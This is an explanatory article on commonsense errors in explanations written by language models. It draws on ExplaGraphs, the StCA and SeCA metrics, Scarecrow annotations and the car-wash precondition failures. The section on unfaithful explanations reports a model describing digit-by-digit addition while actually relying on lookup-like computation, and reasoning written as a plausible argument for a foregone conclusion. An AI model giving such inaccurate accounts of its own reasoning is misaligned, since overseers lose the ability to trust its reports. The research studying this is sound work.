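# Commonsense errors in explanations generated by language models

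## What is a commonsense error in a generated explanation?

A commonsense error is a statement or relation in a generated text that conflicts with what almost any adult knows about everyday life. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such errors in translations, summaries and conversation, and also when they explain an answer. Researchers have long used the category. In *CRoW*, Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2023) searched about 94,000 computational-linguistics papers for error analyses that listed commonsense or world knowledge among the causes, and ended up with 82 papers covering roughly 25 tasks. Such errors are awkward in explanations because the reader is relying on the text to supply a reason.

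A small example comes from ExplaGraphs, a collection of debate items in which a system must explain why an argument supports or counters a belief. One item pairs the belief "Since fast foods are greasy and fattening, banning them would control obesity" with the counterargument "McDonalds has salads". In *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2022) trained Google's 2020 model T5 to write the explanations. Its output for this item included the line "fast food; has context; salads".

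T5's line is hard to read as a sensible claim, although both nouns belong to the debate and the task permits the relation "has context". *EXPLAGRAPHS* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the collection, gives "factory farming; has context; necessary" as a proper use of the relation, meaning roughly that factory farming is necessary for the purposes of the debate. Read the same way, T5's line means "fast food is salads". A looser reading, that fast food is found alongside salads, is closer to sense but gives no reason against a ban. The argument only works if it includes the restaurant, which T5's line leaves out by linking the two foods directly. In the human-written explanation for the same item, salads and fast food are both part of McDonald's, so McDonald's is not greasy and fattening.

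### How a model writes an explanation

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point.

In the fast-food case, the starting text was an instruction followed by the belief, the argument and the stance ("counter"), and the output was a string of bracketed facts. "Salads" was presumably a strong candidate to follow "fast food; has context;" because it occurs in the argument, and every training example takes at least two of its concepts from the argument. The loop also produces many sensible lines, since the model's probabilities reflect much of what people have written about food and restaurants. But nothing in the loop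 compares the finished line with the world, so a fluent sentence is weak evidence that its facts are right.

The form of an explanation affects how easily people can spot errors in it. A free-text explanation consists of ordinary sentences. A structured explanation has a fixed form that a person or program can check piece by piece. Each piece is usually a triple, which is one fact in the form "concept; relation; concept". For instance, annotators working for Ismayilzada and colleagues recorded the idea that a water shortage is a type of effect as "water shortages; IsA; effect". Drawing each concept as a dot (a node) and each relation as an arrow between two dots (an edge) turns a set of triples into a graph. An explanation graph is a connected set of triples, without cycles, that shows how an argument supports or counters a belief.

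ExplaGraphs also limits each concept to three words and each graph to between three and eight edges, and it requires at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument. The relations come from a list adapted from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. The ban on cycles prevents circular reasoning and repetition. For example, once a graph contains "vegans; antonym of; meat eaters", the same triple in reverse adds no information.

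A program can check all of these rules, and structural accuracy (StCA) is the share of generated graphs that obey them. Semantic accuracy (SeCA) is the share that obey them and also make sense and yield the right stance. T5's fast-food graph obeyed the rules but didn't make sense. Saha and colleagues estimate SeCA with another model, which infers a stance from the belief and the graph. That model could in principle still infer the right stance from a graph with one silly edge, so SeCA is not a count of commonsense errors.

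Readers are more likely to overlook a commonsense error in prose than in a triple. "Fast-food places sell salads too, so a ban would also remove some healthy meals" is a good reason. If a garbled version leaves out the restaurant, a charitable reader will often fill it in without noticing, whereas a reader of the triple "fast food; has context; salads" has to fill it in knowingly.

### Commonsense knowledge and plausibility

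Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, describe commonsense knowledge as the understanding of everyday phenomena and experiences that people share, and note that speakers usually leave it unstated. Douglas Lenat, who started the long-running CYC project to write such knowledge down by hand, observed in 1995 that telling another person one of these facts would probably confuse or insult them. One of his examples is that you have to be awake to eat.

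*Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) offers a more usable test for sorting actual statements. Commonsense knowledge must concern general concepts rather than named individuals, be shared by most people, and not belong to a specialty such as chemistry. For example, it is commonsense knowledge that houses have rooms, but not that the Palace of Versailles has 700 rooms.

*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared older definitions and then checked which features best predicted how trained annotators sorted test questions. The two best predictors were whether people can learn the knowledge from their own experience and whether it rests more on mutual belief than on proof or a written source. This standard counts "mountains are high" as common sense, but not the height of Mount Fuji.

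The same annotators found that many questions in well-known "commonsense" tests require another type of knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons. In samples of 100 questions, these made up 27% of CommonsenseQA and 56% of its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0. Of four models from 2023, three did about four to seven percentage points worse on the genuine commonsense questions, while ChatGPT showed no consistent gap. Do and colleagues also quote a 2024 survey in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis takes the opposite view, that the borders between these categories are so vague that defining them would be wasted effort. He may well be right about borderline items, but this matters less for judging explanations, because the interesting cases there are far from borderline.

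Commonsense statements also allow exceptions. It is still true that sunny weather is usually warm, even if one sunny morning is freezing. Plausibility, meaning how well a described fact or event fits ordinary knowledge of the world, is therefore a matter of degree. Cui and colleagues give the example of a penguin, for which black is a more plausible color than green. In another of their examples, which asks where one would find farmers with newly harvested crops, "farm" is a better answer than "truck", but "truck" is not absurd. A commonsense error is at the bottom of this scale, where Do and colleagues place the claim that a person is likely to go to sleep when hungry.

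### Errors of other kinds

An explanation can be wrong without violating common sense. For example, "The Palace of Versailles has 70 rooms" is an error of encyclopedic fact. The number is off by a factor of ten, but most adults wouldn't notice without looking it up. They could spot the error in the fast-food edge just by reading carefully.

An invalid inference is an error in the step from premises to conclusion. In the argument "salads are food, and some food is fattening, so some salads are fattening", every statement is true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The same pattern with "cucumbers" in place of "salads" leads from true premises to the false conclusion that some cucumbers are fattening. A checker that examined each statement separately would miss the error in the salad version.

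An unfaithful explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. They cite an experiment that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table, with components that respond to adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it generated a description of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description is a correct account of addition, but it leaves out the lookup the model used.

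An explanation can also be faithful without making sense, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. In 2025, Anthropic asked whether the steps its model Claude writes out are sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". The T5 experiments were designed so that a separate model predicted the stance and T5 then wrote a graph to fit it. Even a flawless graph therefore could not have shown how the system arrived at "counter".

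One error can belong to more than one category. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the perimeter of a right triangle, gives the hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the final sum without mentioning the correction. The 16 is a calculation error, and the unexplained switch to 13 indicates that the written steps did not produce the answer.

### Whose common sense?

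The definition of a commonsense error refers to "almost any adult", so it depends on how much adults agree. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured this agreement in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They had 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, rate 4,407 short statements between them. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most people would.

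They used the answers to compute a "commonsensicality" score for every statement, √(*c* × *a*). Consensus, *c*, is 2 × |*d* − 0.5|, where *d* is the share of raters who agree with the statement, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority view. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 raters agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so *c* is about 0.73, *a* is about 0.95, and the score is 0.83.

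The median statement scored 0.70, according to the supplement to a 2025 preprint that reuses the data. Since awareness was generally higher than consensus, that score implies that roughly 75 to 85% of raters gave the same answer. This is solid agreement, but well short of "almost any adult". Knowledge at Wharton reports that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to a person's score, but skill at inferring other people's thoughts did.

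Whiting and Watts also looked for large groups of people who share many beliefs, but found that most groups with shared beliefs contain few people or share few claims. This finding calls for some caution because each person rated only about 1% of the statements. A trained model predicted the remaining answers, according to *Commonsensicality*, an account from the researchers' own laboratory, CSSLab.

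The scores also depend on which statements were chosen. More than a third came from books of aphorisms, political campaign emails and news stories, and some, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up" (12 of 21 raters agreed), would be expected to divide people. Statements of fact scored about nine points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life.

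In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions. Twenty-five of the models did worse than the median person at agreeing with and predicting the human majority. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants. Nearly all of these models date from 2022 to 2024 (the newest, GPT-5, is from August 2025), so the ranking is mostly out of date. A low score also doesn't mean that a model makes commonsense errors. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing with the line about showing up, but nine of the 21 human raters disagreed with it too.

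In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves and scored every statement separately in each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, while the best model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43. Part of the disagreement between the halves is noise, because each half supplied only about a dozen ratings per statement. Correcting for this with the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the full panel. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that correct labels are unlikely to exist for common sense, and they cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's labels. Their conclusion is more plausible for aphorisms than for simple facts such as "A ball is round", and the study's 4,407 statements include both.

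People who judge explanations should therefore distinguish contested claims from errors. The human-written graph in the fast-food case includes the claim that McDonald's is not greasy and fattening, which many adults would dispute. Under Saha and colleagues' rule, anyone judging a graph accepts its subjective claims as true and checks only whether they lead to the stance. The rule does not excuse T5's edge, because people on both sides of the McDonald's question could agree that the edge is meaningless.

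The number of judges also affects which statements are labeled errors. In ExplaGraphs, three people checked each human-written graph, and the majority decided. If 95% of adults would reject a statement, a majority of three independent judges will reject it more than 99% of the time. If only 60% would reject it, a majority will do so about 65% of the time, and three other judges could easily reach the opposite verdict. Without the rate of unanimous judgments, an error count based on three judges per item therefore mixes plain errors with matters of opinion.

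## What kinds of commonsense error occur?

Judges who agree that a line is wrong may still disagree about what is wrong with it. One reader could say that T5's "fast food; has context; salads" uses the wrong relation, while another could call it a sensible idea that leaves out the restaurant. Classifying each error by the smallest change that would repair it settles most such cases. T5's line would be roughly sensible if "has context" were replaced with "antonym of", which the task also permits, so the error counts as a wrong relation.

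Under this rule, commonsense errors fall into seven kinds. A reader can spot four in a single statement: a wrong relation, a reversed polarity, an impossible property or part, and an implausible event or actor. To spot the other three, the reader must consider the rest of the text or the situation it describes: statements that cannot all be true, a missing precondition, and facts that do not support the conclusion.

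### Errors within one statement

A wrong relation connects two sensible concepts in a way that almost no adult would accept. In 2022, Saha and colleagues gave the example "loss of jobs; is a; humane" to illustrate the faulty edges they deliberately created by swapping relations in correct graphs, so that T5 could learn from bad examples. *Vera* (2023) includes real mistakes by ChatGPT that people had reported online. In one from January 2023, ChatGPT stated that the time a given number of cars take to travel a fixed distance is "directly proportional to the number of cars", which would mean that ten cars need ten times as long as one.

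A reversed polarity is a missing or extra "not". ExplaGraphs offers many chances to make this error because relations such as "desires" have a negated version, "not desires". Saha and colleagues report that T5 often confused "causes" with "not causes". The resulting statement isn't always absurd. One human-written graph claims that McDonald's is not greasy and fattening. Many adults would find this claim more believable without the "not", but the graph would no longer counter the belief.

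Some statements give an object a property or part that it could not have. *Retrieve, Caption, Generate* (2021) includes the phrase "a body of water standing on rocks", which a version of T5 generated when asked to combine a few everyday words in one sentence. Presumably "stand" was one of the words, and the model attached it to the wrong noun. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a longer text, in which a doctor uses a stethoscope to monitor a patient's blood pressure "on the display". This category also includes errors about how the parts of an everyday object fit together.

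An error involving an implausible event or actor usually matches an action with the wrong actor or object. *CommonGen* (2019), which introduced the word-combining task, lists "giving massage to a table" among the outputs. A survey, *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), attributes another example to OpenAI's GPT-2: "A dog throws a frisbee at a football player."

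Extra information about the world can introduce commonsense errors. *Retrieve, Caption, Generate* supplied models with photo captions to make their sentences more realistic. Given the words "chase", "ball", "owner", "dog" and "throw", plain T5 generated "owner throws a ball to his dog during a chase", which is fine. The version with captions generated "A dog is throwing a ball at its owner". Its captions described a dog with a frisbee and mentioned no person, which may be why it made the dog the thrower.

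### Errors that depend on context

Statements can each be plausible alone but contradict each other. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news paragraph in which Mall of America plans to furlough hundreds of employees but has no plans to restrict anyone's working hours. A reader needs to know what a furlough is to see the conflict. Recognizing a flat contradiction, such as "the shop is open and the shop is not open", requires no knowledge of the world, so it is more an error of logic than of common sense.

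A missing precondition is an everyday requirement that a plan fails to meet. The standard example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants a clean car walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away? Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that both give numbered reasons for walking. One answer gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. Driving 50 meters is inefficient, so a reader who checked only the stated reasons could easily approve the explanation.

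*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides hidden preconditions into five families. The car wash problem belongs to the "presence" family, in which an object must be at the destination. The other four cover cases where the chosen means can't do the job, a condition for the action doesn't hold, the service doesn't offer what the person needs, or the plan misses a step or a time window. One of the paper's examples is a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document.

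In the last kind of error, each fact is acceptable but together they give no reason for the conclusion. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*, studied models that had to explain why a statement goes against common sense. For "The school was open for summer", one model generated "The school wasn't open for summer". A human explained that summer is typically vacation time for schools.

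ExplaGraphs (Saha et al., 2021) requires an explanation graph to do more than paraphrase the belief, to connect the argument to the belief without gaps, and to lead to only one stance. For example, "factory farming; desires; banned" doesn't explain why someone would want to ban factory farming. However, the people who checked the graphs used the single label "incorrect" for incoherent facts, paraphrases and missing connections, so we can't tell from the number of "incorrect" graphs how many contained an incoherent fact.

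An unsupported conclusion stretches the term "commonsense error" a little, since every stated fact may be true. I would still include it when almost any adult would see that the facts don't support the conclusion, because offering them as an explanation implies that they bear on it.

Other classifications group failures by cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes "fundamental" failures, which stem from how models are built and trained, from limits in particular domains and from answers that change when a question is slightly reworded. These categories are useful to someone trying to fix a model, but a person judging one explanation usually can't tell which applies.

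### Invention and omission

Commonsense errors also differ in whether the model adds something false, such as a dog throwing a frisbee, or leaves out something obvious, such as the car at a car wash. Deleting or correcting words fixes the first kind of error, but fixing the second requires adding a fact.

*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) examined 100 errors from each of several OpenAI models that had to judge whether one event in a text caused another. A common error was to invent a condition, absent from the text, that would make the causal link work. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did this more than the older text-davinci-003, although GPT-4 introduced less incorrect commonsense knowledge.

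A model can miss a hidden precondition in one case and over-apply it in another, acting as if it applies when it does not. For example, someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car, so a model that recommends driving so that the car will be there is over-applying the precondition. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, all ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, over-applied preconditions more often than they missed them.

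### Scarecrow: errors marked by ordinary readers

Scarecrow, the annotation scheme that Dou and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt to count many kinds of error in generated text. They designed it for people without training in linguistics and revised it over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers annotated 60 paragraphs. The final version has ten types in three groups:

- Language errors: grammar and usage, off-prompt (unrelated to the opening sentence or in conflict with it), redundant, self-contradiction, and incoherent.
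- Factual errors: bad math, encyclopedic, and commonsense.
- Reader issues: "needs Google" and technical jargon. These mark passages that a reader can't check or understand unaided, which may be perfectly correct.

Scarecrow defines a commonsense error as anything that violates a basic everyday understanding of the world. The training examples include a dress stitched at a spa, 100,000 astronauts living high above the South Pole, and heat in 2021 that has effects in 2017. The category covers most errors that are visible in a single statement. It excludes self-contradictions, even those that readers need everyday knowledge to notice, so Scarecrow's commonsense counts are lower than a count of all seven kinds would be.

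Dou and colleagues took the first sentence of news articles from January 2020 and had GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Grover and GPT-3 continue it. They also included the real continuations. Ten workers read each paragraph without knowing its source. For each problem they found, they highlighted the smallest span of text that contained it, chose a type and a severity, and explained their choice. In total, workers marked more than 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs.

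Commonsense errors became less common as models grew from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Training on news articles also helped. Grover, which was trained on them, had fewer commonsense errors than GPT-2 XL, a model of the same size. Human text had the fewest, but still had some. In a typical sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, ten readers together marked about 39 commonsense errors, so each reader marked an average of one in roughly every 13 paragraphs.

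Self-contradictions, however, were less common in GPT-2 Small than in most of the larger models, probably because its text was so incoherent that it rarely contained a clear claim to contradict. A better model may therefore make fewer absurd statements but give readers more chances to notice conflicts between sensible ones.

Decoding settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, had a large effect on total errors. When GPT-3 always used the most probable token, workers marked more errors in its text than in GPT-2 XL's. Adding a frequency penalty, which makes tokens less likely the more often they have already appeared, reduced errors to about the number in human-written text. More randomness led to more off-prompt text but less repetition. These totals combine all eight error types, so we can't conclude from them that decoding has a large effect on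 commonsense errors in particular.

The apparent tie with human writers was also misleading, because most of the errors marked in the human articles were false alarms. One of the researchers reread a sample of the marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's best text pointed to real errors, compared with 9% of those on human text.

Workers were especially unlikely to agree on commonsense errors. When Dou and colleagues compared one worker's marks with those of the other nine, only 17% of the tokens marked as commonsense errors had the same label from anyone else. This was the lowest figure for any of the ten error types, compared with 88% for redundant text. Some of this disagreement may come from workers overlooking real errors or choosing a neighboring label such as "incoherent". Still, I trust the trend across models more than the exact rates.

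Scarecrow is also limited for explanations because workers had to highlight words, and an omission has no words to highlight. In the car-wash answers, a worker could have marked the advice to walk, but the scheme has no label for a missing requirement.

### What later schemes count

No published study appears to have applied Scarecrow's commonsense category to models from 2025 or 2026. Later schemes either define the category differently or drop it.

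*Shepherd* (2023) defines a commonsense error as an output that "lacks relations that should be known from the general world", which seems to fit omissions better than inventions. ROSCOE, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, also has a commonsense category. In Shepherd's human-annotated data, commonsense errors made up 41% of the errors on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, but only 3% on GSM8K, which contains school math problems. These shares don't measure how often a model fails, but they show that commonsense errors can look central or negligible depending on the task.

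For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional copy-editors mark problems in news articles, including some by GPT-4o, o1-pro and Claude. Their annotation scheme has codes for factuality and coherence but none for common sense. The paper's opening examples include advice to put glue on pizza and to eat a rock a day, and it treats both as non-factual claims. An editor would presumably mark them under factuality, as they would a wrong date.

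*Lost in Stories* covers newer models and sorts errors into 19 subtypes in five categories: timeline and plot, characterization, world-building, factual detail, and style. Li, Guo and colleagues asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to find contradictions. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged about one error per 88,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about one per 19,000.

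To test the checker, the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Professional web novelists found 171. If the checker does equally well on natural errors, the true error rates are still low, at about 1.6 times the reported ones.

These rates mostly concern statements that cannot all be true, because the checker pairs conflicting passages. It can catch one of the paper's examples, an iPhone in Victorian London, because the story states its setting. It would probably miss a dog that throws a frisbee unless another passage ruled that out.

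## How often do explanation graphs contain commonsense errors?

Nobody appears to have published a count of nonsensical edges in generated explanation graphs. Researchers instead report semantic accuracy (SeCA), which commonsense errors lower, as do several other problems. The most informative figures are for T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. In 2022, about a third of its well-formed graphs were judged semantically incorrect, and the true share was probably higher because the automatic evaluator tended to accept incorrect graphs. GPT-4's published SeCA scores are much lower, between 2 and 14, but most of its graphs failed because they broke the structural rules.

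### How people wrote the reference graphs

ExplaGraphs contains 3,166 items on 71 debate topics, including factory farming, school uniforms and nuclear weapons. A system has to predict each item's stance and generate the graph. The test set covers nine topics that aren't in the training set, so a model can't do well just by repeating graphs it has seen.

The items are deliberately tricky. Crowd workers wrote the beliefs and arguments, and for the test topics they had to write pairs that a program trained to predict stances would get wrong. If the program got a pair right, the worker rewrote it, with three or four tries in all. Saha and colleagues did this to get arguments that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. Error rates on the test set may therefore be higher than on ordinary debate points.

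Other workers then wrote the graphs. The web page checked the rules of form as they typed, so every human-written graph obeys them. Three verifiers then checked whether each graph made sense. They saw the belief and the graph but not the argument, and the graph passed if most of them inferred the known stance from it. This test was demanding because the graph had to contain everything a reader needed.

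Only 67% of the graphs passed at the first attempt. Another worker edited each failed graph by adding, removing or replacing triples, and the verifiers checked it again. After one round of edits 81% passed, and after two rounds 90% did. Each round therefore repaired fewer than half of the remaining failed graphs (14 of every 33, then 9 of every 19). The workers had all passed two qualifying tests, and the editors were those with the best records, so the task is hard even for capable people with ordinary commonsense knowledge.

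Some of the finished graphs still contain odd edges. *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2023) reproduces the human-written graph for the belief "Cosmetic surgery should be banned", which includes the edges "risky; used for; human body" and "banned; used for; risk". Readers can follow the argument that the surgery should be banned because it is risky and the body is precious. But neither edge makes much sense as a statement about the world, and a strict judge would mark both relations as wrong.

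Han and colleagues also asked two assessors to rank the human-written graph against graphs from two fine-tuned models, on 100 items where the models got the stance right. The human graph came first in 87 of the 200 rankings and last in 75. The assessors agreed only slightly (Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So the human-written graphs are a useful reference, but they contain errors, and people don't consistently prefer them.

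### What StCA and SeCA measure

An item has to get past three checks to count toward SeCA:

- **Stance.** If the system predicts the wrong stance, the item fails, whatever its graph looks like.
- **Form.** A program tests whether the graph obeys the rules of form. The share of all items that get this far is the structural accuracy (StCA).
- **Meaning.** A classifier reads the belief and the graph and answers "support", "counter" or "incorrect". The share of all items for which it gives the right stance is SeCA.

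Human-written graphs obey the rules of form by construction, but their StCA is 91.0 rather than 100 because of the stance check. For the remaining 9% of items, the stance program gave the wrong answer even when given the belief, the argument and the human graph.

The classifier in the last check is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Saha and colleagues trained it on the graphs in their collection, using the verifiers' labels, and on bad graphs they made by inserting, deleting or swapping edges. It classifies each graph as a whole and doesn't mark individual edges.

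This means that a graph with a nonsensical edge can pass. Take the belief "Factory farming should not be banned" and the argument "Factory farming feeds millions". Suppose a model generates this graph:

- factory farming; made of; millions
- factory farming; has context; necessary
- necessary; not desires; banned

The first edge is absurd. The other two come from the human-written graph and are enough to reach "support" on their own, so a classifier could easily give the right answer. The graph also meets every structural rule.

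Another of Saha and colleagues' measures suggests that this is a real risk. They removed one edge at a time and checked whether a second classifier became less confident of the right stance. Even for human-written graphs, only 46.8% of edges counted as important by this test. If deleting an edge often doesn't lower the classifier's confidence, replacing it with nonsense may often not lower it either, although they didn't test that directly.

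A sound graph can also fail. In the fast-food example, a graph can counter the belief by claiming that McDonald's is not greasy and fattening. To label this graph "counter", the classifier has to infer that a claim about one restaurant chain undermines a ban on a whole type of food. The graph gets no credit if the classifier answers "incorrect" instead, or if the system predicted the wrong stance at the start.

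Saha and colleagues measured how often the classifier errs by having people check every well-formed graph from five systems. The people and the classifier gave the same label 68% of the time. For all five systems, the classifier accepted more graphs than people did. With T5-base, the smaller version of T5, about 155 of the 400 test items had the right stance and a well-formed graph. The classifier accepted about 76 of these graphs, while people accepted about 42. For human-written graphs, the difference was small (83.5% of items against 80.3%).

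SeCA can therefore miss commonsense errors, and its score can also drop for unrelated reasons, so it isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the commonsense error rate.

### How T5's graphs failed

In 2022, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on all 2,368 training items and examined the graphs it generated for the test set. 91% of its output strings could be read as graphs. Of the graphs, 20% were disconnected, 6% contained cycles, and 14% used fewer than two concepts from the belief or from the argument. StCA was 51.0 and SeCA was 34.7, compared with 91.0 and 83.5 for human-written graphs.

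The failures of form add up to 49 (9 + 20 + 6 + 14), which leaves exactly 51. This is slightly suspicious, because the stance program was also wrong on 12.8% of the items, and the scoring procedure is supposed to drop those. Perhaps some graphs had two faults, or the faulty graphs and the wrong stances overlapped. The paper doesn't explain it, so form alone could account for anywhere between 36 and 49 of every 100 items.

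None of these faults is a commonsense error. A disconnected graph can consist entirely of true statements. Saha and colleagues give an example about the belief that autonomous cars are more dangerous than cars with human drivers. Two of their improved models generated graphs with meaningful edges, but the graphs were disconnected and therefore structurally invalid.

To isolate meaning, one can look only at the graphs that reached the last check:

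34.7 / 51.0 ≈ 0.68

So 68% of the well-formed graphs passed and 32% failed. The same calculation for human-written graphs gives 83.5 / 91.0 ≈ 0.92, a failure rate of about 8%. The gap in meaning between T5-large and people is therefore about 24 percentage points, much smaller than the 49-point gap in SeCA.

People's first drafts failed verification 33% of the time, almost the same rate as T5-large's well-formed graphs. This comparison favors T5-large, because human verifiers judged the drafts and the more lenient classifier judged the model's graphs. For T5-base, people accepted only 55% as many graphs as the classifier did. If that ratio held for T5-large, people would have accepted its graphs for about 19 of every 100 items instead of 35, and a little over 60% of its well-formed graphs would have failed. This is a rough guess, since the gap between the classifier and people may be larger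 or smaller for a better model.

The larger models' well-formed graphs failed the classifier's check less often. The failure rate was 51% for T5-base and 32% for T5-large. For BART, a similar model from Facebook, it was 49% for the base version and 35% for the large one.

More training data also helped. With 500 training items, T5-large had a StCA of 42.5, and 51% of its well-formed graphs failed on meaning. With 1,000 items, StCA rose to 49.2, but the failure rate was still 52%. With 1,500 items, StCA barely changed and the failure rate dropped to 35%. T5-large may have learned the form of the graphs before their meaning. It may also have learned the phrasing that the classifier tends to accept, since both were trained on the same collection. Each result appears to come from a single training run, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

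A system built to follow the structural rules can still produce graphs that don't make sense. One system in the 2021 paper first chooses the concepts, then solves an optimization problem to link them into a connected graph without cycles. Its StCA was 62.5, the best of the five systems, but 68% of its well-formed graphs failed the classifier's check and people rejected 80% of them. Saha and colleagues report that many of the incorrect graphs contained incoherent facts or facts that conflict with common sense, but they don't give a number. This is the closest the paper comes to reporting a commonsense error rate.

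The systems also differed in how often their graphs included a concept from outside the belief and argument, such as "good for society". The structured system's graphs did so 98% of the time, compared with 25% for T5-base and 78% for human-written graphs. A model that mostly rearranges the words it was given has fewer chances to state something false about the world, but it is more likely to leave out the fact the argument depends on, as T5 did with "fast food; has context; salads".

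Branching explanations, in which two facts must combine to support a third, seem to be harder to get right than simple chains, in which each fact leads to the next. The structured system's SeCA was 23.9 on development-set items whose human-written graph was a single chain, but 11.6 on items whose graph branched. StCA was nearly the same for the two groups (63.3 and 61.0).

Some evidence doesn't depend on the SeCA classifier. A program that predicted stance from only the belief and argument was right 87.2% of the time. Adding the human-written graph raised accuracy to 91.0%, while adding a graph that T5-base had generated without knowing the stance lowered it to 69.0%. T5-base's graphs must often have supported the wrong stance or otherwise misled the program, though a missing "not" could cause this as easily as an absurd edge.

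### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Han and colleagues tested whether larger models could do the task from a handful of examples, rather than the thousands T5 needed. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a short instruction followed by two or six solved examples, and scored the results on the 398 development-set items. In half of the runs, the instruction also listed the permitted relations. The last column of the table shows the share of well-formed graphs that were semantically incorrect, calculated from the published scores.

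| Model | Examples | Relations listed | Stance correct (%) | StCA | SeCA | Well-formed graphs failing on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | no | 76.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | yes | 73.6 | 20.9 | 4.3 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | no | 78.9 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | yes | 79.7 | 21.1 | 4.3 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | no | 95.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | yes | 94.5 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 67% |
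| GPT-4 | 6 | no | 95.5 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | yes | 95.0 | 27.9 | 13.8 | 50% |

GPT-4 predicted about 95% of the stances correctly, more than any of the fine-tuned models in the study, but its graphs scored far worse. A reader who saw only the SeCA scores might conclude that GPT-4 understood the arguments but gave nonsensical explanations at least 86% of the time.

The StCA column shows why this would be a mistake. In GPT-4's best setting, about 5 of every 100 items failed on stance, 67 on form and 14 on meaning, and 14 passed. These figures assume that Han and colleagues removed items with wrong stances first, as the original scoring procedure does. If they didn't, even more items failed on form.

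Many of the structural failures probably came from the prompt. The instruction was to produce a "commonsense explanation graph" that explains the stance, but it omitted the minimum of three edges, the ban on cycles, and the need to take two concepts from the belief and two from the argument. GPT-4 had to infer these rules from the examples. Listing the relations tripled its StCA in the two-example runs, from 6.5 to 19.6, though the list is unlikely to have taught GPT-4 anything about the world.

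An answer can also break a rule and still make sense. One item in the collection pairs the belief that urbanization harms natural habitats with the argument that it creates jobs. An older GPT-3 model answered with "jobs; not harms; natural habitats". This claim is debatable but understandable. It breaks the rules because "not harms" isn't one of the 28 permitted relations.

The GPT-4 graphs that obeyed the rules still failed on meaning fairly often. In the six-example runs, their failure rate was 41% without the list of relations and 50% with it. The rate for T5-large, a much smaller model from 2020, was 32% on the same development set. Taken at face value, these rates mean GPT-4 was worse than T5-large at writing sensible graphs.

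This result shouldn't be taken at face value, because the numbers are small. With two examples and no list, only 26 of GPT-4's graphs were well-formed, and 8 of those passed. The well-formed graphs also aren't a random sample, because each setting produced them for a different set of items. In the six-example runs, adding the list produced 23 more well-formed graphs but only 3 more that passed. The extra graphs may have been worse or covered harder items.

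The classifier may also bias the comparison against GPT-4. Both the classifier and the fine-tuned T5 were trained on graphs from ExplaGraphs, while GPT-4 was shown only a few of them. The classifier could therefore label sensible explanations "incorrect" more often when their style differs from that of ExplaGraphs. Han and colleagues' human ranking can't be used to check this because it covered only the fine-tuned models and the human-written graphs.

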